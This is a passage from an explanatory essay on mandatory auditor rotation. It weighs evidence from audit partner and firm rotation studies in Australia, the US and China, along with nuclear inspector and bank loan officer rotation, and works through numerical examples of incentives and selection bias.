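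The NRC's experience is good evidence that a regulator can fear familiarity even when no fee depends on the result. It does not show that objectivity lasts ten years, or that it used to last five, because the Commission changed the limit for reasons of staffing and money. The seven-year limit for audit partners in the international ethics code may also partly reflect what firms can staff.

Besides relocating, inspectors at certain nuclear fuel plants must spend at least one week a year at another site "to enhance objectivity", according to the NRC manual *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026). They must also work at least 50 hours a year on nights, weekends or holidays, and should avoid a predictable pattern. They should not normally return to a plant even after working elsewhere, which is stricter than the rules that allow an audit partner back after a few years.

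The NRC also looks for bias against a plant. Its *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards a plant, and requires supervisors to assess this every year. A long relationship can produce a grudge as well as a friendship, although this rarely comes up in the debate on auditors.

### Rotation and scepticism in the laboratory

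Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) found in *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers on Audit Quality* that a fresh auditor is not always better, contrary to what we would expect if familiarity dulls a reviewer. Participants played managers, who could misreport, and auditors, who decided how hard to check. Some auditors kept the same manager while others rotated. To vary the auditors' outlook, the experimenters asked some to judge how honest the manager was and others to judge how dishonest.

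Rotation improved audits when auditors were looking for honesty. When they were looking for dishonesty, it made audits worse.

A likely reason is that repeated contact gives an auditor information as well as comfort. A trusting auditor will take a run of clean reports as a reason to check less, and rotation interrupts this. A suspicious auditor can use the same history to spot a manager who has started to lie, but loses that history when rotated to a new manager. Auditing standards require an attitude between the two, assuming neither dishonesty nor unquestioned honesty. The experiment therefore does not settle whether rotation would help an auditor who follows the standards, but it suggests that rotation would help most in firms where auditors trust too easily.

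### How far inspectors resemble auditors

The best evidence that a returning reviewer may find less even when the client does not pay comes from Florida's inspectors and the FDA's investigators. Paying audit fees from a public fund, for instance, would therefore probably not remove the whole problem. Money may still play some part, since an inspector can hope for a job in the industry.

The size of the effect may differ in auditing. A restaurant inspector can see most of a kitchen in one visit, so a newcomer is at little disadvantage, but a new auditor of a multinational is at a large one. Violations are also easier to count than material errors, which most companies do not have in a given year.

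Short and colleagues' data separate experience in the job from familiarity with a particular factory. Auditors reported more violations the longer they had worked for the auditing company, up to a peak at a little under nine years on the study's rounded estimates. Each extra training course taken by a team's best-trained member added about 0.14 reported violations, so two courses would roughly offset the drop of 0.3 when an auditor returned to a factory. Sending an experienced, well-trained auditor to an unfamiliar client would keep most of the benefit of experience and avoid that drop, and an audit firm can do this by reassigning its own staff.

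All of these studies followed individual inspectors, so they support replacing the people on an audit more than replacing the firm. Predictability is the exception, because partners in one firm share an audit manual, software and rules for choosing samples, and a client that has learned them may keep its advantage when a new partner arrives.

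## What changes when only the lead partner rotates

Partner rotation ends the personal relationship but leaves the firm's future fees in place, while firm rotation affects both. Comparing the two rules should therefore help separate familiarity from economic dependence in real audits, as long as changing the partner actually breaks the relationship.

The rules also differ on some less obvious points:

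| Threat | If only the partner changes | If the firm changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the client's managers | Ends for the partner, though other staff may stay | Ends for the whole team |
| Getting used to the client's figures | New partner, but the same files and mostly the same staff | New partner, staff and files |
| The client's knowledge of how the auditor works | Mostly remains, because the firm keeps its methods | Ends |
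| Reluctance to expose last year's mistake | Ends for the partner, remains for the firm | Ends |
| The partner's own income from the client | Ends on a known date for one partner, then starts for the next | Ends on a known date |
| The firm's future audit fees | Remain | Limited to the years left in the term |

A new partner can admit a past mistake more freely than the old partner, but less freely than a new firm could. If the new partner finds that last year's accounts were wrong, they have to tell the client that the partner's own firm approved them, which may lead to a lawsuit or an inspection finding against colleagues. Changing the partner also does little if the firm's culture discourages objections, as Montenegro, Meira and Silva (2023) note in *The investors’ prospects on mandatory auditor rotation*.

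### How a firm hands an audit to a new partner

The rules say when a partner must leave, but firms decide how to find and prepare the next one. Dodgson, Agoglia and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 American audit partners about this process for *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Partner Rotations*. At five of the largest firms, the handover starts a year or more before the change, according to the summary in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025). In a practice researchers call shadowing, the firm introduces the successor to the client as a "relationship partner", who follows the audit but makes no decisions.

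When the lead partner leaves, the successor takes over the working papers, which record what the firm tested in earlier years and why it accepted the figures. Much of the field staff usually stays, the audit method is the same, and a second partner still reviews the main judgments. New partners also put extra effort into their first year. Even so, American partners told Daugherty and colleagues (2012, summarised by Biswas and colleagues) that they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. Under a five-year limit, that can leave only two years of full understanding, so firms have a good reason to start the learning early.

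Shadowing also carries over part of the old relationship. The successor first sees the client's most doubtful estimates alongside the partner who accepted them, and gets to know the managers before having any duty to challenge them. Someone who shadows for two years and then leads for five will have known those managers for seven years by the end.

American rules count the relationship partner as an audit partner. In August 2003, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said that a relationship partner may serve for seven years and must then stay away for two, a longer term and a shorter break than the lead partner's (answers reproduced in PwC, 2003).

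The benefit of a fresh look can also be lost before the new partner starts, if the client helps choose that partner. Strategic Finance's *selecting the right audit partner* reported that only 15 percent of company finance managers mentioned independence and objectivity among the qualities they look for, and 23 percent discussed integrity. One controller, the manager who runs a company's accounting, wanted "Someone who I can like as a person".

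The 15 percent is a weak measure of how many managers care about independence, because some may value it without thinking to mention it. But a firm that wants to keep the client has an incentive to propose candidates the managers will like, and they are unlikely to like a partner known for being difficult. Under the rule, a client can still choose several lenient partners in a row, though it can't keep the same one for decades.

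### Long-serving partners in Australia

Researchers can study partners only if they know who led each audit, and US audit firms did not have to disclose this until 2017. Australian partners have signed audit reports in their own names since the 1970s, and until the early 2000s the law let them stay with a client indefinitely. *Audit partner tenure and audit quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) used data from that period to examine whether quality fell when partners stayed for a long time.

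One of Carey and Simnett's three measures was how likely auditors were to issue going-concern opinions on companies in financial distress. Partners became less likely to issue them as their tenure grew, and audit quality was lower where a partner had served for more than seven years. Since these opinions mostly reflect willingness to report, the decline looks more like a fall in the chance of reporting a problem than in the chance of finding one.

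Biswas and colleagues report the decline only among clients of audit firms outside the six largest, which makes it harder to blame familiarity alone. A small firm depends more on each client and probably has fewer partners who can review a colleague's judgment or take over an audit. Ryken, Radich and Fargher, in *Audit partner rotation*, found that long partner tenures were more common outside Australia's three major cities, which fits that explanation.

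Carey and Simnett's study would be hard to repeat in Australia today because, under the five-year limit, researchers can no longer observe what happens after the seventh year. Ryken and colleagues found that compulsory rotation significantly reduced the number of long tenures.

### What new partners find in the United States

Before American audit firms had to name their partners, researchers looked for the names in companies' published correspondence with the SEC. When the SEC questions a company about its accounts, the company sometimes copies its audit partner on the reply. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, used these letters from 2006 to 2014 to identify a sample of 568 cases, some with a change of partner and some without.

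Misstatements were no more or less frequent after a new partner arrived, but companies discovered and announced more restatements. New partners therefore seem to be better at finding old errors than at preventing new ones. Both findings can hold because a misstatement is counted in the year whose accounts were wrong, and a discovery in the year someone noticed. If a company overstated its profit from 2008 to 2010 and a new partner spotted the error in 2011, the misstatements would fall in the old partner's years and the discovery in the new partner's first year.

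Laurion and colleagues also found larger deferred tax valuation allowances after a change of partner. A company with past losses can record its expected future tax savings as an asset only if it is likely to make enough profit to use them. The allowance reduces that asset, so a larger one suggests that the new partner had less faith in the managers' forecasts. The researchers could not always tell compulsory changes from voluntary ones, and the companies they studied were larger than average.

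Kuang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States*, looked only at compulsory partner changes, identifying 171 by searching more than 1.3 million company filings, and found no fresh-look benefit. Their only statistically significant result, which they call somewhat limited, was that accounts may be more likely to contain a material misstatement after the change, particularly when the audit firm had not served the client for long. We would expect this if a new partner relies on colleagues who know the client, because a recently appointed firm has fewer such colleagues.

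An earlier American study by Litt and colleagues (2014) also found lower audit quality in a new partner's first two years. The study could only estimate when partners changed, by assuming that each stayed exactly five years after a company hired a new audit firm. Many of those estimates were probably wrong, since later data showed that 38 percent of partner changes within the largest US firms came before the five-year limit.

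Those later data come from *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, for which the PCAOB gave Gipper, Hail and Leuz confidential records. According to CPA Practice Advisor, their sample covers 3,300 clients of the six largest American audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes between 2008 and 2014. They measured audit quality by accruals, restatements, weaknesses in companies' internal controls and inspection findings.

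On average, audit quality did not decline as partners approached the five-year limit, and there was little sign that new partners brought a fresh look. The one exception, which supports Laurion and colleagues, was that companies announced more restatements in the first two years after a change. The transition was more disruptive, and more likely to affect quality, when several members of the audit team were new to the client at once. This is a concern for firm rotation, under which almost everyone is new.

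After a compulsory change of partner, the firm worked more hours and charged lower fees, and both effects reversed over the following years. Even small changes of this kind are expensive for the firm. In the earlier example, if a new partner cut the fee of 10 by 2 percent and raised the cost of 8 by 2 percent, the surplus would fall by nearly a fifth, from 2 to 1.64.

That looks like a small version of the loss firms accept on a new client. Firms seem to be spending money to keep the relationship, which makes sense only if they expect to earn it back later. The result is some evidence that the firm still has an interest in future fees after the partner changes, although the new partner may also just have less bargaining power.

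Researchers disagree about who bears the cost. *Costs of mandatory periodic audit partner rotation* (2017) found that rotation affected audit fees and how promptly companies received their audit reports, and concluded that it is costly to clients and investors as well as auditors. These effects persisted in later partner changes, so a firm's long experience with a client did not fully replace the departing partner's knowledge. Gipper and colleagues' fee result deserves more weight for large American clients, because the researchers could see the actual dates of the partner changes.

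### Why a finding of no effect is hard to interpret

If audit quality barely changes when partners rotate, five years may be too short for familiarity to do much harm. Gipper and colleagues suggest this, but allow that American courts and regulators may be strict enough to keep partners alert anyway. The first explanation is consistent with Carey and Simnett, who found that quality declined after the seventh year. If it is right, the steady quality is a success for the rule. Testing it would require a comparison with partners who stayed longer, but the rule prevents most partners from doing so.

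The gains and losses could also cancel out. Suppose the old partner has an 85 percent chance of finding a material error and an 80 percent chance of reporting it once found, which gives 68 percent overall. If the new partner has a 76 percent chance of finding it and a 90 percent chance of reporting it, the overall chance is still about 68 percent. A study of the accounts would show no change, even though the new partner was less knowledgeable and more independent.

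A third explanation is that a thorough handover passes on the old partner's assumptions along with the files. Outgoing partners may also become stricter in their final year, as Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found in China. Quality would then rise before the successor arrives, and a comparison of the two years would show no improvement.

Economic dependence would produce the same result. If auditors accept doubtful accounts mainly because the firm wants to keep the client, replacing the partner should make no difference, because the firm wants to keep the client just as much afterwards.

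The answer can also depend on the comparison. According to Chi and colleagues (2009), the accounts of Taiwanese companies that had to change partners in 2004 were about the same quality as those of companies that did not, but lower in quality than their own accounts a year earlier.

The firm has as much to lose under the new partner as under the old one, so money alone does not explain why restatements of earlier errors rise after a rotation. The new partner either notices things the old one had stopped noticing or finds it easier to admit someone else's mistake. Both are effects of long association, but only the first is habituation, and we cannot tell them apart from a count of restatements.

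### Partner changes compared with firm changes

Biswas and colleagues, including Peter Carey, who also worked on the 2006 study, studied Australia again with much more data. Their working paper covers 25,756 yearly accounts from 3,192 listed companies between 2004 and 2023. It separates 1,573 compulsory partner changes, 5,167 earlier partner changes within the same audit firm, and 2,668 changes of audit firm. About 77 percent of partner changes within a firm happened before the five-year limit required them.

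Audit quality, measured by accruals, did not change after a compulsory partner change or in the new partner's later years. When the company switched audit firms, quality did not improve in the first year but was better from the second year to the fifth. The weak first year was more pronounced at smaller audit firms, with smaller clients and under less experienced partners.

If the improvement with a new firm is real, it more likely comes from replacing the whole team and its methods than from the new firm depending less on the client's money. Australia sets no limit on how long a firm may stay, so in DeAngelo's model the new firm has just as much to lose by objecting as the old one had.

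It may also reflect which companies switch. These changes were voluntary, and a company may replace its auditor when its accounts are already in poor shape or when new managers arrive to fix them. In the same paper, quality also improved, compared with the old partner's last year, after voluntary changes of partner within the same firm, but not after compulsory ones. This suggests that voluntary changes tend to come when quality is low, and that it then improves.

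The paper also examines only accruals, because Australian data on restatements are not available. It cannot test for the rise in discovered errors reported in the American studies, or for the missing going-concern warnings that Carey and Simnett found.

Montenegro and colleagues compared mandatory firm rotation and mandatory partner rotation in Portugal from 2009 to 2020, using companies' stock market performance. Firm rotation was associated with better performance and partner rotation was not, which they interpret as a sign that investors trust a new firm more. Portugal only began to require firm rotation in 2016, so the result is based on few years of data, and share prices can reflect what investors believe about auditors even if audits have not improved.

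## How the prospect of a successor changes the incumbent's behaviour

Most studies of partner rotation examine what happens after the new partner arrives, but a rotation rule may also change how the outgoing partner or firm behaves before leaving.

The incumbent knows in advance which audit will be its last. The successor will then read the old working papers and check the opening balances, which are the figures carried forward from the previous year's accounts. If those balances contain an error, the successor may well find it, and people will ask why the incumbent approved the accounts. An incumbent who expects this has a reason to make the client correct the error before handing over.

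A successor can find some errors more easily than others. Suppose managers overstate the stock in a warehouse by 3 million dollars to raise profit. The next year starts with the same false figure, and correcting it would take 3 million off that year's profit, so the managers have to keep overstating the stock. A new auditor who attends the stock count can find the gap years later. If the managers instead record January's sales in December, one year's profit is too high and the next year's is too low, so a successor who arrives two years later will find nothing wrong with the opening balances.

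### When it pays to report

The earlier condition for speaking up becomes simpler if objecting is certain to cost the auditor the client. The auditor then reports a problem if

P(later discovery) × loss from discovery > future income at risk

In the earlier example, a firm with no time limit had a stake of 20. Suppose a discovered error would cost the firm 50. The table shows how a time limit and a higher chance of discovery change its decision.

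| Situation | Chance of discovery | Expected loss from silence | Income at risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, no successor | 10% | 5 | 20 | Stay silent |
| Ten-year limit, seven years left, successor ignores the old files | 10% | 5 | 9.7 | Stay silent |
| No time limit, but an outsider checks the files | 30% | 15 | 20 | Stay silent |
| Ten-year limit, seven years left, successor checks the files | 30% | 15 | 9.7 | Report |

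With these numbers, the firm reports only when it faces both the end date, which leaves it less to lose by objecting, and the extra check, which leaves it more to lose by staying silent.

The last row is somewhat optimistic. If fees rise to 11.25 under the limit, the stake with seven years left is 15.8, and the firm waits another year before it objects. The potential loss from a successor is also distant. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a loss of 15 seven years from now is worth only about 7.7 today, so even at the lower fee the firm would wait until five years remained. With both adjustments, it would wait until three years remained. The successor effect should therefore be weak early in a term and strong near the end.

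In its final year, the outgoing firm has no stake in keeping the client, so it would object to problems even if no successor were going to read its files. A rise in reported problems just before a departure therefore does not prove that the prospect of a successor caused it.

### Loan officers who expect to be moved

Some banks rotate loan officers for a similar reason. *Information and incentives inside the firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2010) studied a large multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina. Each officer handled lending to several companies, recommended how much to lend them and rated their risk every month. An officer who gave a company a bad rating was also admitting that loans they had recommended might fail.

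The bank recommended that an officer handle a company for no more than three years. Managers did not always follow the rule, but an officer who reached the 34th month with a company had a 58 percent chance of being replaced within the next three months. The deadline depended on when the officer had taken over the company, not on how the company was doing, so the researchers could separate the effect of the deadline from changes in the company's health.

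Their 2008 working paper covers 1,248 companies and 100 officers, and its main analysis runs from December 1997 to December 2001. The researchers compared each officer's ratings with those that other banks gave the same company in the same month. Half the companies borrowed from seven or more banks. If a company got into trouble, the other banks' ratings should have worsened too, but a change in one officer's frankness should have affected only that officer's ratings.

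Officers rated the safest companies 1 and riskier ones 2. At the end of an officer's first year with a company, a company rated 2 was about 20 percentage points more likely to default within twelve months than one rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference was zero, so the officer's rating added no information beyond the other banks' ratings. By the end of the third year it was 28 points. Officers had become too optimistic and then, as the deadline approached, downgraded the companies that were more likely to default.

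A separate computer-generated rating, which did not use the officer's judgment, showed no such pattern. Officers who kept their companies past the deadline also became franker, which is the best evidence that the prospect of a successor can have this effect even if no successor comes.

The model in the paper explains why officers hid bad news and why a successor changed that. Good officers make sound loans and also notice trouble, so admitting that a loan has gone bad counts against an officer on one skill and in favour on the other. Here is an example with invented numbers:

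- Half of all officers are skilled, and the bank does not know which.
- Loans turn out well 70 percent of the time for skilled officers and 30 percent for the rest.
- Skilled officers notice a bad loan 65 percent of the time, and the rest 35 percent.

When a loan officer admits to a bad loan, the bank lowers its estimate of the chance that the officer is skilled from 50 to 44 percent. If the bank expects officers to hide bad news, silence leaves the estimate at 50, so the officer says nothing. Now suppose that a successor will take over and has a 50 percent chance of noticing the problem. If the successor reports it, the estimate for the old officer falls to 30 percent. If not, it rises to about 57 percent. Hiding the problem therefore leads to an average estimate of about 43 percent, so the officer does slightly better by admitting it.

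The officers' careers fit this account. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage about 15 percent fewer companies, while a downgrade in the first six months did no harm. The harm to an officer's career was greater when a successor exposed the bad news than when the officer admitted it. It was two to four times as large according to the paper's introduction, and four to five times according to its detailed results. Officers over 38, the oldest quarter, did not change their ratings as the deadline approached, probably because their reputations were already settled.

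The loan officers worked for a bank that wanted to hear bad news, and borrowers could not dismiss them for a bad rating, whereas auditors may lose a client whose managers do not want to hear bad news. The study is therefore strong evidence that fear of exposure can make people franker, but it does not show whether that fear would outweigh a large audit fee. It also shows a drawback of relying on the deadline, since the officers' ratings were at their worst at the end of the second year, two-thirds of the way through the term. If auditors behaved the same way under a ten-year limit, they might hide problems for much longer.

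### Chinese partners in their last and first years

The closest test in auditing comes from China. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang used data on audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor gets a client to make before it publishes its accounts. Researchers rarely see these because companies usually publish only the corrected figures. Adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's final year before a compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

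Audit adjustments are a better sign of audit quality than most of the usual measures, because the auditor must both find the error and insist on correcting it. But the number of adjustments also depends on how many errors managers make, so a rise could partly mean that the accounts were worse to begin with.

The successor effect could explain the final-year rise, but so could the simpler explanation that a departing partner has less to lose by annoying the client. The first-year rise suggests that departing partners did not correct everything. The Argentine bank's officers seem to have been more thorough, since they were about ten times as likely to downgrade a company in the third year as their successors were after taking over.

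The Chinese partners handed over to colleagues in the same firm. If the successor effect explains the rise in their final year, even the prospect of a colleague's review may make a partner more careful.

### What has to be true for the threat to work

The prospect of a successor can change the incumbent's behaviour only if the successor will be able to see what the incumbent did. A successor who reads only the published accounts can see that the incumbent accepted the figure for bad debts, but not which warnings it set aside. An EU rule requires an outgoing firm to share with its successor its earlier reports to the audit committee, so the firm knows that a competitor will read them.

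A successor's access is of little use if nobody can prove who was wrong. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) distinguishes hard information, which a manager can verify, from soft information, which depends on an employee's personal judgment. A successor can use hard information to show that the predecessor hid something. When the information is soft, the employer cannot tell which of them is to blame for a bad result, so both can put in less effort without being held responsible. The paper's loan data show that rotation can worsen performance in such cases.

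Some of the information in an audit is easy for a successor to verify, and some is not. A successor can confirm a bank balance with the bank, but may have trouble proving that a forecast of a subsidiary's profits was unreasonable when the predecessor accepted it. This seriously limits the effect that the prospect of a successor has on the incumbent, because auditors are most likely to give the client the benefit of the doubt on such estimates.

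The successor also needs a reason to report the incumbent's errors. A new partner may be reluctant to expose a colleague's mistake, although the rise in restatements that Laurion and colleagues found suggests that some do so anyway. A new firm does not have to protect the old one, and could be blamed if it accepts an error that is later discovered. In South Korea, outgoing and incoming firms have openly disputed which of them was right. But a new firm starting a ten-year term has nine more years of fees ahead of it, and may not want to begin by telling the managers who hired it that their old accounts were wrong.

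A change of auditor may do little to bring errors out. Computerwoche's *Will Mandatory Auditor Rotation Help?* describes a 2003 study of 562 companies that restated their accounts. The study found no evidence that changing auditors beforehand affected whether the auditor prompted the restatement. However, companies without a rotation rule often choose when to change auditors, so successors under a compulsory rule might do better.

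The penalty for an exposed error must also be large enough to change the predecessor's decision. If a discovered error cost the firm 30 instead of 50, the expected loss in the last row of the table would be 9, and the firm would stay silent with seven years left. The penalty must also fall on the person who makes the decision. A partner about to retire may worry as little about a successor as the older loan officers did, unless regulators can still fine or ban the partner for past audits.

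For rotation to change the incumbent's behaviour, the departure must also be lasting. China used to let a partner return to a client after two years. According to *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?*, companies that had larger audit adjustments just before the two years were up were more likely to get their old partner back, and returning partners tended to treat these clients more favourably. These companies appear to have used the old partner to escape a stricter one. An auditor who was sure of coming back after two years for another five would have a stake of about 6.3 at departure instead of zero. A successor who expects the old partner to return may also be slower to criticise that partner's work.

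### Effort in the final year

An auditor who will soon lose a client may spend less time on it. Amanda Winn, an accounting researcher at the University of Kansas, found that experienced auditors put in less effort before a compulsory partner rotation and start to "disinvest their time with the client", according to the University of Kansas' *Audit effort affected by partner rotation and board inspections, study finds* (2021). Their effort did not drop when they expected the PCAOB to inspect their work. Expecting someone to check the final audit, whether a successor or an inspector, seems to affect how much effort auditors put in.

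Less effort lowers the chance of finding an error, while a smaller stake and the fear of a successor raise the chance of reporting one. Suppose an approaching departure raises an auditor's chance of reporting a known error from 80 to 95 percent. If the chance of finding the error falls from 85 percent to below about 72 percent, the auditor is still less likely overall to find and report it.

Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) studied audits in the final years before a client replaced its auditor. In those years, the auditor was more likely to charge higher fees and to issue a going-concern opinion, but the company was also more likely to restate its accounts later. Aier and colleagues conclude that departing auditors have more bargaining power but seem to put less effort and fewer resources into the work. But companies that choose to change auditors may already have troubled accounts, which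 could explain both the going-concern opinions and the restatements. A mandatory rule would make healthy companies change auditors as well, so its effect on restatements could be smaller.

American data on partner rotation are more reassuring. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, an earlier version of their study of PCAOB records, found signs that firms worked to limit disruption and audit failures around a mandatory rotation. Audit hours fell over a partner's term, but audit quality held steady, so partners may have needed fewer hours as they learned the client.

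A firm that is only changing partners has good reason to do the final year's audit well, because it wants to keep the client. Under firm rotation, it has no such reason unless it hopes to sell the company other services later. It may prefer to send its best people to clients it can keep, so findings on partner rotation probably understate the risk of a weak final year when the whole firm must leave.

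Hertzberg and colleagues suggest making rotation random, because the loan officers who were never moved became just as frank as those who were. Random rotation would cost less than moving everyone. Auditors would also not know which year was their last, so they would have no final years in which they had little to lose and could plan to slacken. If a firm in the earlier example had a one-in-ten chance of having to leave after each audit, it would always have about 9 at stake, compared with 1.8 one year before a fixed departure.

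## Why new auditors miss errors, and what studies of tenure can show

An outgoing firm may be more candid if it expects a successor, but the successor knows least about the client during its first audit. A new firm can be completely independent and still miss an error because it looked in the wrong place. Opponents of rotation can cite many studies showing that audits go wrong more often in a firm's early years with a client. Those studies are weaker evidence than they seem, because companies that choose to change auditors differ from companies that don't.

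### What a new auditor has to learn

Auditors test samples, so what they find depends on where they look. The auditor of a manufacturer with 40 subsidiaries, for example, has to learn how a sale gets from the order book into the accounts, where a clerk can change an entry by hand, which subsidiaries still use an old computer system, and which local managers earn a bonus for reaching a profit target. Manuals and the previous firm's files contain much of this, and a new firm can read them in a few weeks.

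Learning to judge a company's estimates takes longer. Suppose the managers set aside $4 million every year for warranty repairs and then spend $6 million. An auditor who has watched this happen three times will want a good reason to accept $4 million again. A new auditor can compare old estimates with later spending, but has not heard the managers explain away the last three shortfalls.

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how much this knowledge can matter. A company's accounts have 100 areas where a material error could be, one contains an error, and the auditor has time to test 20 closely.

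- An auditor who knows the client well narrows the search to 25 areas, and the error is among them 90 percent of the time. Testing 20 of the 25 gives a 72 percent chance of finding it.
- A new auditor can only narrow the search to 40 areas, and the error is among them 80 percent of the time. Testing 20 of the 40 gives a 40 percent chance.

To reach 72 percent, the new auditor would have to test 36 areas, nearly twice as many. It usually has to do this extra work by the same deadline as its predecessor. *On the Political Decision of Audit Market Regulation* (2021), a study of how long EU companies keep their auditors, warns that a tight deadline can make a first audit less intensive. In a GAO survey quoted by TXCPA (2024), the Texas accountants' society, nearly all the larger audit firms that replied expected first-year costs to rise by more than 20 percent.

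In 1989, three years after Simunic and Stein complained that the learning curve was unproven, Palmrose found that audit hours fell as a firm's tenure grew. A learning curve could explain this, but so could auditors who had stopped looking hard. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of audit quality as well as hours.

### Failures in the early years

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, sorted alleged audit failures by the year of the engagement when it campaigned against rotation in the early 1990s. Its *Statement of position regarding mandatory rotation of audit firms* (1992) comes from that campaign. In a letter to the US tax authority, quoted in Aprio's *AICPA Opposed to Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation*, the institute said studies had shown audit failures to be "3 times more likely in the first two years".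 This ratio needs independent support, because the AICPA represents firms that rotation would cost money and an alleged failure is only an accusation.

Some of that support comes from auditors' own experience. In a 1989 survey by Loebbecke and colleagues, 121 audit partners knew of 354 cases of irregularities, nearly a quarter of them at new clients. Irregularities were more common at new clients only if fewer than about a quarter of the partners' clients were new. If one client in ten was new, for example, irregularities were about three times as common at new clients as at older ones.

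Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu's *Inquiry into Auditor Independence* (2002), a submission to an Australian parliamentary committee, pointed to a more careful study. Geiger and Raghunandan (2002) checked whether US companies that went bankrupt between 1996 and 1998 had received a going-concern warning in their last audit report before the bankruptcy. They called a missing warning a reporting failure. Auditing standards do not require auditors to predict bankruptcy, so some of these auditors had broken no rule, but investors would probably still have seen the missing warning as a failure.

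All 117 companies in the sample had shown signs of financial distress before bankruptcy, such as losses or negative working capital, and half had received a warning. The auditor had served for three years or fewer at 42 of the 117 companies and for more than six years at 40. After allowing for a company's size, its financial stress, any default on its debts and the time between the report and the bankruptcy, Geiger and Raghunandan found that newer auditors were less likely to have given a warning. The effect faded after about five years, and tenure beyond six years made no significant further difference.

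Geiger and Raghunandan offered two explanations. The first is that a firm that has just paid to learn about a client wants to keep it long enough to recover the cost. In DeAngelo's model, that cost is already sunk and should not affect the firm's decisions, but Geiger and Raghunandan cite research on organisations showing that people do take sunk costs into account. A new firm may also fear that outsiders will blame it if the client dismisses it within a year or two. The second explanation is that auditors learn to be more sceptical of managers' plans after seeing several fail.

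Carey and Simnett found seemingly the opposite in Australia, where going-concern warnings became rarer the longer a partner stayed with a client. But they measured the partner's tenure, while Geiger and Raghunandan measured the firm's. A firm could get better at recognising a failing client over time while an individual partner became more reluctant to issue a warning. If both results hold, they support changing the partner but keeping the firm.

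The early-year effect may also have weakened since the 1990s. Read and Yezegel (2016), in *Auditor Tenure and Going Concern Opinions for Bankrupt Clients*, repeated the test on 401 public companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2008, a sample more than three times as large as the earlier one. Among clients of the Big Four, they found no significant link between the auditor's tenure and a missing warning, even when they allowed the effect to change direction over time. These bankruptcies followed the collapse of Enron, which gave auditors good reason to be careful with any failing client. Their result does not rule out an effect at smaller audit firms, which have fewer specialists to help a partner with an unfamiliar client.

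In *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002) used two measures of the quality of the accounts instead of looking at the auditor's report. They studied clients of the six largest audit firms, matched by industry and size. Accounts were worse when the auditor had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight, and they were no worse after nine years or more.

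Most later studies in countries without a rotation rule agree, according to the literature review in Singer and Zhang's *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery* (2018). Myers, Myers and Omer (2003) found lower-quality earnings, measured by accruals, where the auditor was newer. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found more fraudulent reporting where tenure was short. Fraud is a more serious outcome than unusual accruals, but it also requires a dishonest manager, who may have other reasons for changing auditors.

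### How risky clients make new auditors look worse

Companies in trouble quarrel with their auditors more often. Managers may dismiss an auditor who objects and look for a more lenient one, and auditors may resign from a client whose accounts worry them. Either way, the company gets a new auditor because its accounts were already bad. This selection problem means that a study comparing new auditors with long-serving ones will find more failures among the new ones, even if both do the same work.

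Imagine 10,000 companies, of which 2,000 are risky and 8,000 are sound. Each year, the audit fails at 6 percent of risky companies and 0.5 percent of sound ones, however long the auditor has served. Thirty percent of the risky companies change auditors every year, compared with 5 percent of the sound ones. Once this has gone on for many years, the companies divide up as follows:

| Auditor's tenure | Risky companies | Sound companies | Audit failures in a year | Failure rate |
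|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1,020 | 780 | 65 | 3.6% |
| Third year or later | 980 | 7,220 | 95 | 1.2% |

In this example, the failure rate is about three times as high in the first two years, the same ratio the AICPA gave, although inexperience does no harm. Risky companies make up more than half of the clients with new auditors and about an eighth of the others. If a law made every company change auditors every ten years, there would still be 160 failures a year.

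The same problem can hide harm from long tenure. Suppose long-serving auditors grow careless with sound clients, so that from the third year on, the failure rate among those clients doubles to 1 percent. Total failures rise from 160 to 196, but the rate for long-serving auditors is only 1.6 percent. Anyone comparing the two rows would still conclude that long tenure was safe.

Real companies with new auditors look riskier. Singer and Zhang studied companies that later corrected misstated accounts. Of those whose auditor had served three years or less when the misstatement began, 63 percent were making a loss, compared with 41 percent of those whose auditor had served eleven years or more. The companies with newer auditors were also younger and smaller.

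Most of these studies control for losses, size and age, but they cannot control for things researchers do not observe, such as a finance director who lies. Geiger and Raghunandan reduced this problem by studying only distressed companies, but they could not remove it, because distressed companies that change auditors may still be in worse shape than those that keep theirs.

### What voluntary changes leave out

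Even a study that solved the selection problem for voluntary changes might not predict what a compulsory rule would do. Ewelt-Knauer, Gold and Pott (2012), in *What Do We Know About Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation?*, reviewed the research for the Scottish accountants' institute. They found that most studies of company records either link longer tenure to better audits or find no difference, and that audit quality is particularly low in the early years. They also warned that these results are often difficult to apply to compulsory rotation, because most come from studies of voluntary changes or of tenure alone.

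Unlike the voluntary changes in these studies, a compulsory rule would also affect healthy companies that would otherwise have kept their auditor for decades. A new auditor of a healthy company has fewer errors to miss, so the early-year failures in the studies could overstate the harm from a rule. However, many of the companies that rarely change auditor are large multinationals, which new auditors take the longest to understand. For them, the studies could understate the harm.

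An auditor appointed under a rotation rule also knows when the engagement must end. If new auditors are lenient because they want to keep the client, that end date should reduce their leniency slightly. But if they miss errors because they don't yet know the client, every compulsory change would cause those failures again.

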